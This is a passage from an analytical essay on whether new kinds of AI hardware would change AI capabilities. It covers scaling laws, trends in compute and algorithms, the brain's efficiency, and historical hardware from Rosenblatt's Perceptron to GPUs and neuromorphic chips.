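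Learning in hardware is meant to save energy by leaving the weights where they are, but the more often machines pool what they have learned, the more data they have to move. In the French memristor experiments, reading the weights took far more energy than changing them. Better circuits would reduce the energy needed for reading. The machines could also exchange changes less often, but their weights would then diverge, and averaging them would help less.

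### How much better digital learning is

Hinton's second reason, that backpropagation scales better, is a weaker claim about hardware than his first because it concerns only the analog methods found so far. Somebody may still find an analog method that scales, though the burden of proof is on those who expect it.

He has also offered more direct evidence that digital systems learn better. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he told Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more. He took this to suggest that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

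The comparison leaves out how much text each has learned from. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 86,000 years to finish the text that Llama 3 was trained on. A model's greater knowledge after so much training doesn't show that it learns more from each page, and people seem to learn a language from a tiny fraction of that amount. The chatbot does show that a digital system can store a lot in relatively few connections, and that many chips working together can process all that text in a few months.

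### What mortal machines would give up

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects machines to surpass people by learning as brains do, because people are already mortal computers. Digital machines could surpass us partly because they can pool their experience directly and pass on everything they have learned in seconds, which would make them far better organized as a group than any human institution. A machine that stored its knowledge in the quirks of its own hardware would lose much of this advantage and have to rely on teaching, as we do.

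Pooling knowledge between copies can only take AI so far beyond people. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton allowed that training on human data might somehow keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans. If so, a thousand copies that each read a different human library would share very broad knowledge, but perhaps nothing beyond what humans already know. Copies that ran their own experiments would also have their results to share.

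Speed could also make up for some of the loss. Shainline's projected optical network the size of a human cortex would run 30,000 times faster than a brain, so a single machine could do the 86,000 years of reading in about three years, without needing copies of itself. It would still need a way to learn from what it read.

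## How far capability follows from data, algorithms and compute

To learn, a machine needs data and an algorithm as well as fast hardware. The main argument against a new hardware paradigm is that what an AI system can do depends only on its data, its algorithm and the total amount of computation. On this view, the chip matters only because it determines how much computation a developer can afford.

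### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of this view is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, argued that over 70 years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation" beat methods that build in human knowledge. For example, in a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by the US military's research agency, programs with built-in human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton gives similar examples from chess, Go and computer vision. He calls the lesson bitter because built-in knowledge helps at first and researchers are fond of it.

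Sutton's essay supports the case for new hardware more than people who cite it against hardware start-ups may realize. His "ultimate reason" for the pattern is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If conventional chips stopped improving, his argument would be a reason to look for other kinds of hardware. He also mentions that the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 used special hardware.

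The essay does give a reason to doubt that a machine will do better because it resembles a brain. Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think". Advocates of brain-like chips can answer that a chip that learns has no built-in knowledge of chess or grammar, and that learning is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends, along with search. That seems a fair answer for a simple learning rule, but it is less convincing for a design based on a particular theory of cognition, such as Shainline's theory of synchronized rhythms.

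All of Sutton's examples ran on digital computers, so they compare algorithms, not kinds of hardware. The counterargument, when applied to hardware, is that two systems trained with the same algorithm, data and number of operations will have the same abilities whatever chips they use. This is nearly true by definition for digital chips, and it follows for analog chips if a digital machine can simulate them closely enough.

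### What a scaling law contains

Scaling laws put numbers on the counterargument. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token it equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 2 is as uncertain as someone choosing among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens.

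Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants Hoffmann's team had published did not fit its own data. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early.

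The first term, E, is the error that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. Its value of 1.817 corresponds to a choice among about six equally likely tokens. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and doubling N removes about 21% of it. The third is the error due to limited data, and doubling D removes about 22% of it.

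The formula has no term for the kind of chip, which enters only through the training compute, C = 6ND. That compute limits how large N and D can be together. By Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, a developer gets the lowest loss for a given amount of compute with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With the best balance, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of it.

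Hardware that lowers the price of C moves developers along the curve faster. If new hardware also increased β, the machine would learn more from each additional token, which would change the curve itself and give the hardware an advantage that grew with scale. Nobody seems to have measured such a change on a SOEN or a memristor array, and networks with a few thousand weights are too small for a useful measurement.

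The constants describe one type of network, the transformer, trained by backpropagation, and they are uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) combines the exponents of this law with an older formula in which size and data interact. On one large set of runs, the combined formula's errors were about half those of the Hoffmann formula within the tested range (0.41 compared with 0.77), but nearly as large far outside it (2.32 compared with 2.46). *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a related problem that statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which quite different formulas can fit the same results about equally well.

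### Where recent progress came from

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 of the machines behind this growth. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading machines rose 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the performance per chip each rose 1.6-fold. The performance of company-owned machines rose threefold a year if one also counts the switch to less precise arithmetic, which newer chips do faster. The length of training runs also grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the last two figures gives 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, which matches an earlier estimate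 for 2018 to 2024.

Growth in training compute can instead be split into higher spending and better chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these also give about fivefold annual growth in compute.

#### The contribution of software

Estimating how much software contributes is harder, because nobody can observe it directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. They assumed that

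score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

They next assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of the same family, such as the four Llama 2 models, which share algorithms and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. The part of capability that compute doesn't explain is b, which rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Achieving the same rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute every year.

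This estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave central values of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the guess might change from day to day for no good reason. That guess also covers post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

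Taking Ho and colleagues' central value gives the following split. Since the factors multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm.

| Source | Growth per year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5 times | 36% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 12% |
| Software, including better data | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 52% |

Across the whole range for software, the share of chips varies only from 7% to 24%. So better chips have been a minor source of progress by this accounting. (The product of the three factors is about 31, well above the tenfold growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Their figure would leave software only about a twofold gain.)

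This accounting may overstate software's contribution, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed that period's improvements from a small transformer, individually and in combination, and measured how much extra compute the model needed. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models, even after adding improvements from other studies.

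Much of the difference seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scale. The main one was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach better accuracy. Extended to the training compute of 2023, the team's curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a log scale, about 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between parameters and data.

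The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's newsletter objects to extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading, that researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were working toward large scale. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have found other algorithms.

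Gundlach and colleagues' result matters for hardware in two ways. If the best algorithms pay off only with a lot of compute, then a cheaper chip is worth more than its 12% suggests, because it also unlocks software gains. But their experiments also provide a well-studied case of what the hardware argument needs, a steeper scaling curve, and the cause was a new algorithm on ordinary chips. (The transformer did suit GPUs unusually well, which may be an instance of what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery.)

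#### Better data

Some of the "software" gain comes from better training text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired each of seven model designs, published between 2019 and 2025, with each of seven collections of training text from the same years. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, and the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain. The oldest collection was web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest was a filtered copy of much of the public web.

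The experimenters warn that small models have limited capacity and so benefit most from careful filtering. They also say that many design changes made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't show.

#### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year of progress at the frontier. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train.

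It attributes this to post-training techniques that teach a model to reason at length before answering. These can give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the earlier training. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because it was under pressure to release a model and did not yet know how to use them at full size. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's spending on research computing probably rose over the same period.

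Scaling also worked for GPT-4.5. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's initial training compute, and found that it gained at least as much as predicted. A better method also worked, and it cost less.

The index as a whole shows a similar pattern. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This acceleration required no new kind of hardware, but it did require more computation for each answer, and memory bandwidth limits GPUs most when they generate long answers.

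### What a cheaper chip would buy

Suppose a new machine cut the cost of training 300-fold, the factor that Great Sky projects for generating tokens. At five times a year, the frontier's training compute grows 300-fold in

ln 300 / ln 5 ≈ 3.5 years

and 10,000-fold in 5.7 years. With growth of four to six times a year, the ranges are 3.2 to 4.1 years and 5.1 to 6.6 years. Compared with this trend, even an extraordinary chip would only bring the future forward a little.

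But most of that trend is spending. In three and a half years of it, developers would have to spend about 84 times as much on a training run. Compared with the improvement of conventional chips alone, the same saving is much more impressive:

| Trend | Years to a 300-fold gain | Years to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, 5 times a year | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Chip performance per dollar, 1.49 times a year | 14.3 | 23.1 |
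| Energy efficiency of AI supercomputers, 1.34 times a year | 19.5 | 31.5 |

The last row uses Pilz and colleagues' estimate.

The effect of extra compute on the error can be estimated by starting from the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3 70B. By Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, that much compute gives the lowest loss when it trains a model with 246 billion parameters on 4.3 trillion tokens. (Meta chose a smaller model and more text, which makes a model that takes less compute to run.) The 246-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 1.920, of which 0.103 is above E and could in principle be removed.

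| | Same budget | 300 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable error if data can grow | 0.103 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| Total loss if data can grow | 1.920 | 1.854 | 1.837 |
| Tokens needed | 4.3 trillion | 69 trillion | 380 trillion |
| Removable error if data cannot grow | 0.103 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| Total loss if data cannot grow | 1.920 | 1.874 | 1.869 |

Using 300 times the compute removes almost two thirds of the removable error if the data can grow, but less than half if the data are fixed and all the compute goes into a larger model. With fixed data, a further 33 times the compute removes almost no more error, because 0.050 of the error comes from the limited text and adding parameters can't reduce it.

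These small numbers depend on E, whose standard error of 0.03 is nearly as large as the 0.037 in the table. The proportions are more reliable. With Hoffmann's original constants, 300 times the compute divides the removable error by 2.4 instead of 2.8.

A fall in total loss from 1.920 to 1.854 can accompany a large gain in usefulness. By the same formula, going from GPT-3's training compute to Llama 3 70B's lowers the loss by a similar amount, about 0.07, and Llama 3 70B is far more useful, though it also had better data and more post-training. Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows another comparison. With k = 0.168, 300 times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 300, or 0.96, to a model's capability, slightly less than the 1.05 step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

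So if a developer put all of a 300-fold saving on training into a bigger run, it might gain about one more step of that size. At the frontier's average pace of 0.55 a year, that is less than two years of progress from all sources. The saving would be a great commercial success, but it would bring more of the same kind of progress.

### Whether smooth gains bring new abilities

"More of the same" might still include things no earlier system could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than guessing. Larger models suddenly did well on them, even though loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew.

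Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the scores rose gradually instead of jumping. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules.

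Later work revived part of the original claim. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size. On some tests, though, models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring that gave partial credit.

Schaeffer's objection is a good argument against claims that abilities appear unpredictably, but the abilities are still real. Someone who needs a correct 20-step proof has no use for one with only 19 correct steps. For that person, the model that solves 82% of problems can do something that the model that solves 1% can't.

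Hardware that is "only cheaper" could still give a model a new ability, if a lack of compute is what keeps the model below the threshold for it. The ability would not show that the chip was special, since a developer with enough GPUs would cross the same threshold. Performance on tests with thresholds tracks the loss, so anyone who sees a sudden ability on new hardware should first check whether a conventional model with the same loss has it too.

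### When power or data run short

The trends in compute can't continue indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues project that by 2030 the leading AI supercomputer would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect power to be the tightest constraint. Longer training runs will soon stop helping, since runs of much more than a year are unlikely, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

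Spending has a limit as well. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Five more years of growth at 3.5 times a year would bring the cost of one run to about $260 billion.

Limits on power make a strong case for new hardware. If the supply of power stopped growing, the computing power of the largest machines could grow only as fast as their efficiency, which has risen 34% a year. A machine that needed a hundredth of the energy would do the work of the projected 9-gigawatt site with 90 megawatts. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have already done, and a gigawatt data centre takes only about two years to build. Some further growth therefore doesn't strictly require new hardware, but such hardware could still be very valuable even if the counterargument is right.

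Cheaper operations don't, however, increase the supply of human writing to train on. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. That is plenty for the 300-fold case in the table but too little for the 10,000-fold case. Developers can stretch the stock by repeating text, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 to be almost as good as training on new text for up to four passes, though further repetition soon stops helping.

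Developers can also use compute to generate data, as when AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. This works best where a machine can check the results. For other subjects, it is unclear how far text written by models can replace text written by people, and the researchers who ran the data comparison consider this question crucial. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it.

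A cheap chip is worth a great deal if power or money runs out before data, but much less if data run out first, unless the chip also lets AI systems learn more from each example, as people appear to do.

### What the brain's efficiency points to

By the age of 13, a child has heard or read something like 100 million words. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 100,000 times as much. According to the scaling law, even a model with unlimited parameters would have a loss of about 4.0 if trained on only as much text as the child has had, as if it were choosing among 57 equally likely tokens instead of six. Hoffmann's team tested the formula only on far larger amounts of text, but people clearly learn more from 100 million words than it predicts. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI has become much better at learning from limited data, and thinks developers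 have mostly widened and improved the data.

Children also see, hear and touch things. If each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, a four-year-old has received more raw data than all the text used to train Llama 3. But most of those bits are redundant, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so sensory data can explain only part of the difference.

The rest could come from a better algorithm, or from hardware that digital chips can't match. One way to tell is to check whether digital machines have enough computing power. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, with plausible values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The range is wide because nobody knows how many operations it takes to match a synapse.

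The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| | Human brain | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | About 10¹⁵ (10¹³ to 10¹⁷) | About 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Power | 20 watts | Nearly 1 gigawatt |
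| Operations per joule | About 5 × 10¹³ (5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵) | About 1.5 × 10¹² |

By the central estimate, the data centre does as much arithmetic as 1.5 million brains but uses as much power as 50 million. That makes the brain about 33 times as efficient, though the estimates range from a third as efficient to more than 3,000 times as efficient. The brain's hardware therefore probably uses less energy per operation, and engineers have good reason to study it.

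Energy doesn't explain how a child learns from so little, though. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 6.3 × 10²³ in twenty years, a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. Even at 10¹⁷ a second, the total is about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Today's developers already use more operations than a person does while growing up, but their models still need vastly more text, which points to a missing algorithm.

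The size of the human genome supports the same conclusion. Its three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion or more synapses. Evolution must have supplied a fairly compact set of rules for growing a brain and teaching it, and a digital computer can run such rules. They might include useful assumptions about the world, which would give a child a head start that a randomly initialized network lacks. But the genome also specifies cells and wiring, so some of the rules could depend on the brain's physical design.

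Existing hardware is probably enough to run one experiment with a brain-sized network at human speed. On the earlier assumptions, about a thousand GPUs could simulate such a network at that speed if they shared the work perfectly. A defender of new hardware could object that counting operations leaves out communication, which GPUs handle badly in brain-like networks. But even if communication raised the number of GPUs needed a hundredfold, Colossus 2 could still run 15 such networks at once.

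Finding the algorithm would take many experiments, though, and small, quick ones might not reveal it. If they didn't, researchers would need machines that ran large brain-like networks much faster than biological brains, and GPUs might be too slow or too expensive for that. Researchers could then use a SOEN or another fast brain-like machine to discover the algorithm, even if digital computers could run it afterwards.

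## What earlier and current changes of hardware have done for AI

The plan to build a brain-like machine to find out how learning works is nearly seventy years old. Rosenblatt (1958), a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, announced that a machine he called the perceptron would soon be able to recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". Engineers have since built several other kinds of hardware for AI and made promises about most of them. Some of these machines may have given AI a new ability, while others may only have made an existing one cheaper.

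### Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron

The first perceptron was a program that Rosenblatt's team ran on an IBM 704, the type of digital computer that Samuel used for checkers. According to Rosenblatt's theory, a perceptron with 100 units for each of two answers, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify 85% of new squares and circles correctly. Rosenblatt reported that the simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions, but he thought no digital computer could match a physical perceptron's speed and flexibility.

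Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, describe the machine that followed. A camera held 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid, each of which was either on or off. Fixed, randomly chosen wires led from the sensors to 512 association units, and a unit switched on when enough of its inputs were active. Each unit had one weight, a voltage between −11 and +11, which depended on the position of an adjustable resistor. A small electric motor turned the resistor. Up to eight response units added up the voltages they received:

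response = 1 if a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ > threshold, otherwise 0

where v is a unit's voltage and a is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't.

To train the Mark I, an operator showed it a shape and flipped a switch for each wrong response. The machine then sent a correcting voltage to the motors of the active units, which turned until the response changed. The machine learned in hardware, since its weights were physical and it moved them itself. But a person usually decided when it was wrong, and the thesis *Perceptron Redux* stresses how much the machine depended on its operators.

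The machine learned slowly. At full voltage, a resistor took sixteen minutes to make one turn, though the response units could detect a change of a few thousandths of a volt much sooner. Erasing everything the machine had learned took about twenty minutes.

Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reports that the perceptron, when trained to pick out the letter X, recognized all ten X's but also responded to 59% of the other letters, including every E and every O. With simple shapes, some training on what to ignore, and four looks at each image, it recognized X six times out of six and made no mistakes on 30 other images. Half of the machine, used alone, found the silhouette of a ship against a cluttered background in 83% of tests, with 12% false alarms. The experimenters had to trace the silhouettes from photographs because the sensors would have turned a real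 photograph into meaningless black spots.

O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, recounts how American intelligence's National Photographic Interpretation Center, which was struggling to keep up with satellite film, studied the perceptron from 1963 to 1966 in the hope of building a machine that could tell its analysts where nothing had changed. The main obstacle was that someone first had to bring every image to a standard size and orientation. O'Connor blames the project's failure on a lack of processing speed, training images and storage, which took another 40 to 50 years to become adequate. There was also a mathematical limit, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple perceptrons can't learn certain distinctions, such as whether a drawn figure is all in one piece.

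Learning to recognize shapes from examples was close to a new ability for machines in 1960, but it didn't depend on the motors, since the IBM 704 had already done the same thing in simulation. The machine also fell far short of what Rosenblatt had promised. It had a spontaneous mode that needed no teacher, but Rosenblatt had found that without one, the early design eventually gave the same answer to everything, and he had to modify it.

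### Lisp machines

While perceptrons were out of favour, most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. They usually wrote in Lisp, which ordinary computers of the 1970s ran slowly. A Lisp program can store a number, a word or a list in the same place in memory, so the computer has to check the type of each item before using it.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer specially for this language. In the commercial versions, each item in memory carried a few extra bits that recorded its type, and the circuits checked those bits while carrying out each operation. The machines also had circuits that helped find and reuse memory that a program no longer needed. Symbolics and other companies sold them in the 1980s, largely for expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules.

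Lisp machines ran Lisp fast, as promised, and programmers loved them. But by about 1987 general-purpose workstations with good Lisp compilers ran the same programs nearly as fast for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The hardware had never helped with the worst problems of expert systems: extracting rules from specialists was laborious, and the systems failed on cases the rules didn't cover.

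Lisp machines are an awkward precedent for brain-like chips because both build a theory of intelligence into hardware. A company that does this needs a correct theory as well as good engineering.

### Analog neural chips around 1990

Neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, and several laboratories built analog chips for them. Intel's ETANN, introduced in 1989, stored 10,240 weights as electric charge and did about two billion multiplications a second, far more than a personal computer of the time could do. Engineers generally trained the chip's network with the help of a separate computer.

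In 1992 Eduard Säckinger and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories described a network with 136,000 connections that read handwritten digits on a partly analog chip. It read a thousand characters a second with an error rate of about 5%. When the team simulated the same network on a digital computer with 32-bit numbers, the error rate was essentially the same. Few experiments isolate the effect of hardware so well, and in this one the hardware affected only speed.

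Digital processors soon became fast enough for the job, and networks from the same laboratory went on to read cheques for banks on ordinary digital chips. Analog designers also had to deal with noise and low precision in each new product, while anyone with a digital program could make it run faster by buying next year's computer.

### Deep Blue and the chess programs that followed

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It had 480 chess chips, whose circuits generated moves and scored positions. Its builders later put its average speed in the match at 126 million positions a second.

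Such speed buys less than one might expect. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. A program that skips lines it can prove irrelevant still multiplies its work by roughly √35, or about six, every time it looks one move further. At that rate, 480 chips working perfectly together see about three and a half moves further than one chip, counting each player's moves separately:

ln 480 / ln 5.9 ≈ 3.5

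Ordinary computers caught up within a few years. In 2002 Deep Fritz drew a match with the new champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and in 2006 it beat him 4–2, running on a PC and examining around eight million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone, scoring 9½ out of 10. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a six-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, but its results matched those expected of a player rated above any human.

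Deep Blue's chips brought victory over a world chess champion forward by perhaps five to nine years, a real achievement. Later programs achieved more with far less hardware because they had better rules for judging positions and for deciding which lines of play to skip.

### GPUs and AlexNet

Companies designed GPUs to draw video games, not to run neural networks, and sales to players paid for their development. GPUs have still affected AI far more than any machine described so far.

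The turning point was AlexNet, a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained at the University of Toronto in 2012. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog, from about 1.2 million labelled examples. It had eight layers and about 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs.

Researchers score such systems by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label isn't among the system's five best guesses. On the 2010 version of the test, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier method, according to the summary *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). When only the first guess counted, the error rates were 37.5% and 45.7%. In the 2015 contest, a combination of much deeper networks had a top-5 error of 3.57%.

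AlexNet's main ideas were old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a smaller network of the same type to read digits in 1989. A cluster of ordinary processors could also have trained AlexNet, since a GPU does the same arithmetic. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google spent three days training an even larger network, with a billion connections, on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs.

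The GPU made an existing kind of learning fast enough for small teams to experiment with networks like AlexNet. If an ordinary processor had needed twenty times as long to train AlexNet, one run would have taken about 110 days instead of five and a half. A small team could have tried three versions of the network in a year instead of 66, and would probably have given up. A graduate student couldn't have afforded the extra hardware that Google could buy to get around this problem.

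GPUs are also conventional digital hardware. The biggest gain that AI has had from a change of chip came without a new hardware paradigm.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) gives the best reason not to treat these cases as conclusive evidence against new hardware. She uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a bad one. Deep neural networks looked unpromising for decades partly because the processors of the time performed operations one after another, while these networks need a huge number of simple operations at once.

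Hooker thinks the same thing may be happening now. Chip designers tune their products to commercially successful networks, which makes other ideas relatively slow and expensive to test. One of her examples is capsule networks, Hinton's attempt to have a network represent how the parts of an object fit together. Some of their operations run badly on GPUs and TPUs. Computer Architecture Today repeats the warning for newer chips, which are extremely good at matrix multiplication and a few accompanying operations. Researchers whose ideas need other operations have to wait for suitable chips, which nobody will build until those ideas have succeeded.

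If Hooker is right, the failure of the Mark I is weak evidence against learning in hardware, and poor results on GPUs are weak evidence against spiking networks. This also makes premise 1 of the hardware argument more plausible. Digital chips could hold AI back by discouraging people from looking for a better algorithm, even if the chips could run it.

But anyone can say that a losing idea was unlucky. Hooker's argument removes a reason to dismiss an idea without giving a reason to believe in it, and most neglected ideas are presumably neglected for good reason. It would help to look for signs that an idea is good before the right hardware arrives. Deep networks showed such signs in the 1990s, when they were used commercially to read cheques even though training them was slow and few researchers were interested. A brain-like learning rule could do the same in the small simulations described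 earlier.

The GPU's lucky fit with AI also came with unusual advantages. It was cheap, millions of people already owned one, and after 2007 Nvidia's tools let programmers run almost any parallel program on it. Researchers have far fewer chances to find something unexpected with a chip that suits only one theory of learning.

#### Hardware physics and neuroscience

*The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) argues that the physical strengths and limits of hardware have arguably been the main force behind modern AI, and that neuroscience has mattered less so far. Deep Blue succeeded by exploiting what digital circuits do well, and it did not play in a particularly brain-like way. Networks built on matrix multiplication later succeeded because GPUs suit them.

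One thought experiment involves aliens who evolved in a dark ocean and think with laser light. They would need little energy to send signals over long distances, so their minds would probably have a different structure from ours. In the human cortex, communication uses about 35 times as much energy as computation, and much of the brain's design may be a response to that. An engineer who copies this design in a material with different energy requirements is copying a solution to constraints that the material doesn't share.

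Lavdevant and colleagues think neuromorphic engineers have often made this mistake by forcing circuits to behave like an idealized mathematical neuron. Their counterexample is the silicon retina, an early light-sensing chip. A transistor's natural response to a signal resembles the retina's response to light, so the designers could reproduce it with almost no extra work. The chip also turned out to sharpen the edges in an image.

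This opinion paper is by physicists who work on AI hardware, some of whom have applied for patents on neuromorphic computing. Their ranking of physics above neuroscience is hard to test. Without the idea of imitating networks of neurons, GPUs would have had no neural networks to run. The physicists acknowledge that this idea and learning from rewards have both mattered a great deal, but they argue that such ideas succeeded because they don't depend on biological details.

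The paper is useful to both sides of the hardware argument. If hardware shapes algorithms, a machine based on new physics might lead people to algorithms they would never look for on a GPU. But in that case, resembling a brain is no advantage in itself. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Google's engineers considered emulating the brain's architecture a waste of resources. They built TPUs instead, and Google now trains its leading models on them.

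### Large neuromorphic systems

IBM's TrueNorth, introduced in 2014, had a million digital neurons and 256 million synapses and used only 65 milliwatts. The US Air Force and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried it, but Katti and colleagues note that IBM has discontinued it. Intel followed with Loihi, and in March 2020 it announced Pohoiki Springs, a system of 768 Loihi chips with the capacity for 100 million neurons (Intel, 2020). Its 2024 successor, Hala Point, uses Loihi 2 chips and can hold 1.15 billion neurons, which Intel says is about as many as an owl's brain has. Nobody claims that Hala Point can do what an owl does. The comparison is based only on the number of neurons, which doesn't show how they should be connected or trained.

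Katti and colleagues compare the maximum ratings of several chips. TOPS means trillions of operations a second:

| Chip | Type | TOPS | Watts | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Digital neuromorphic | 33.9 | 2.26 | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital neuromorphic | 4.6 | 0.72 | 6.4 |
| HERMES, low precision | Analog in-memory | 63.1 | 6.49 | 9.76 |
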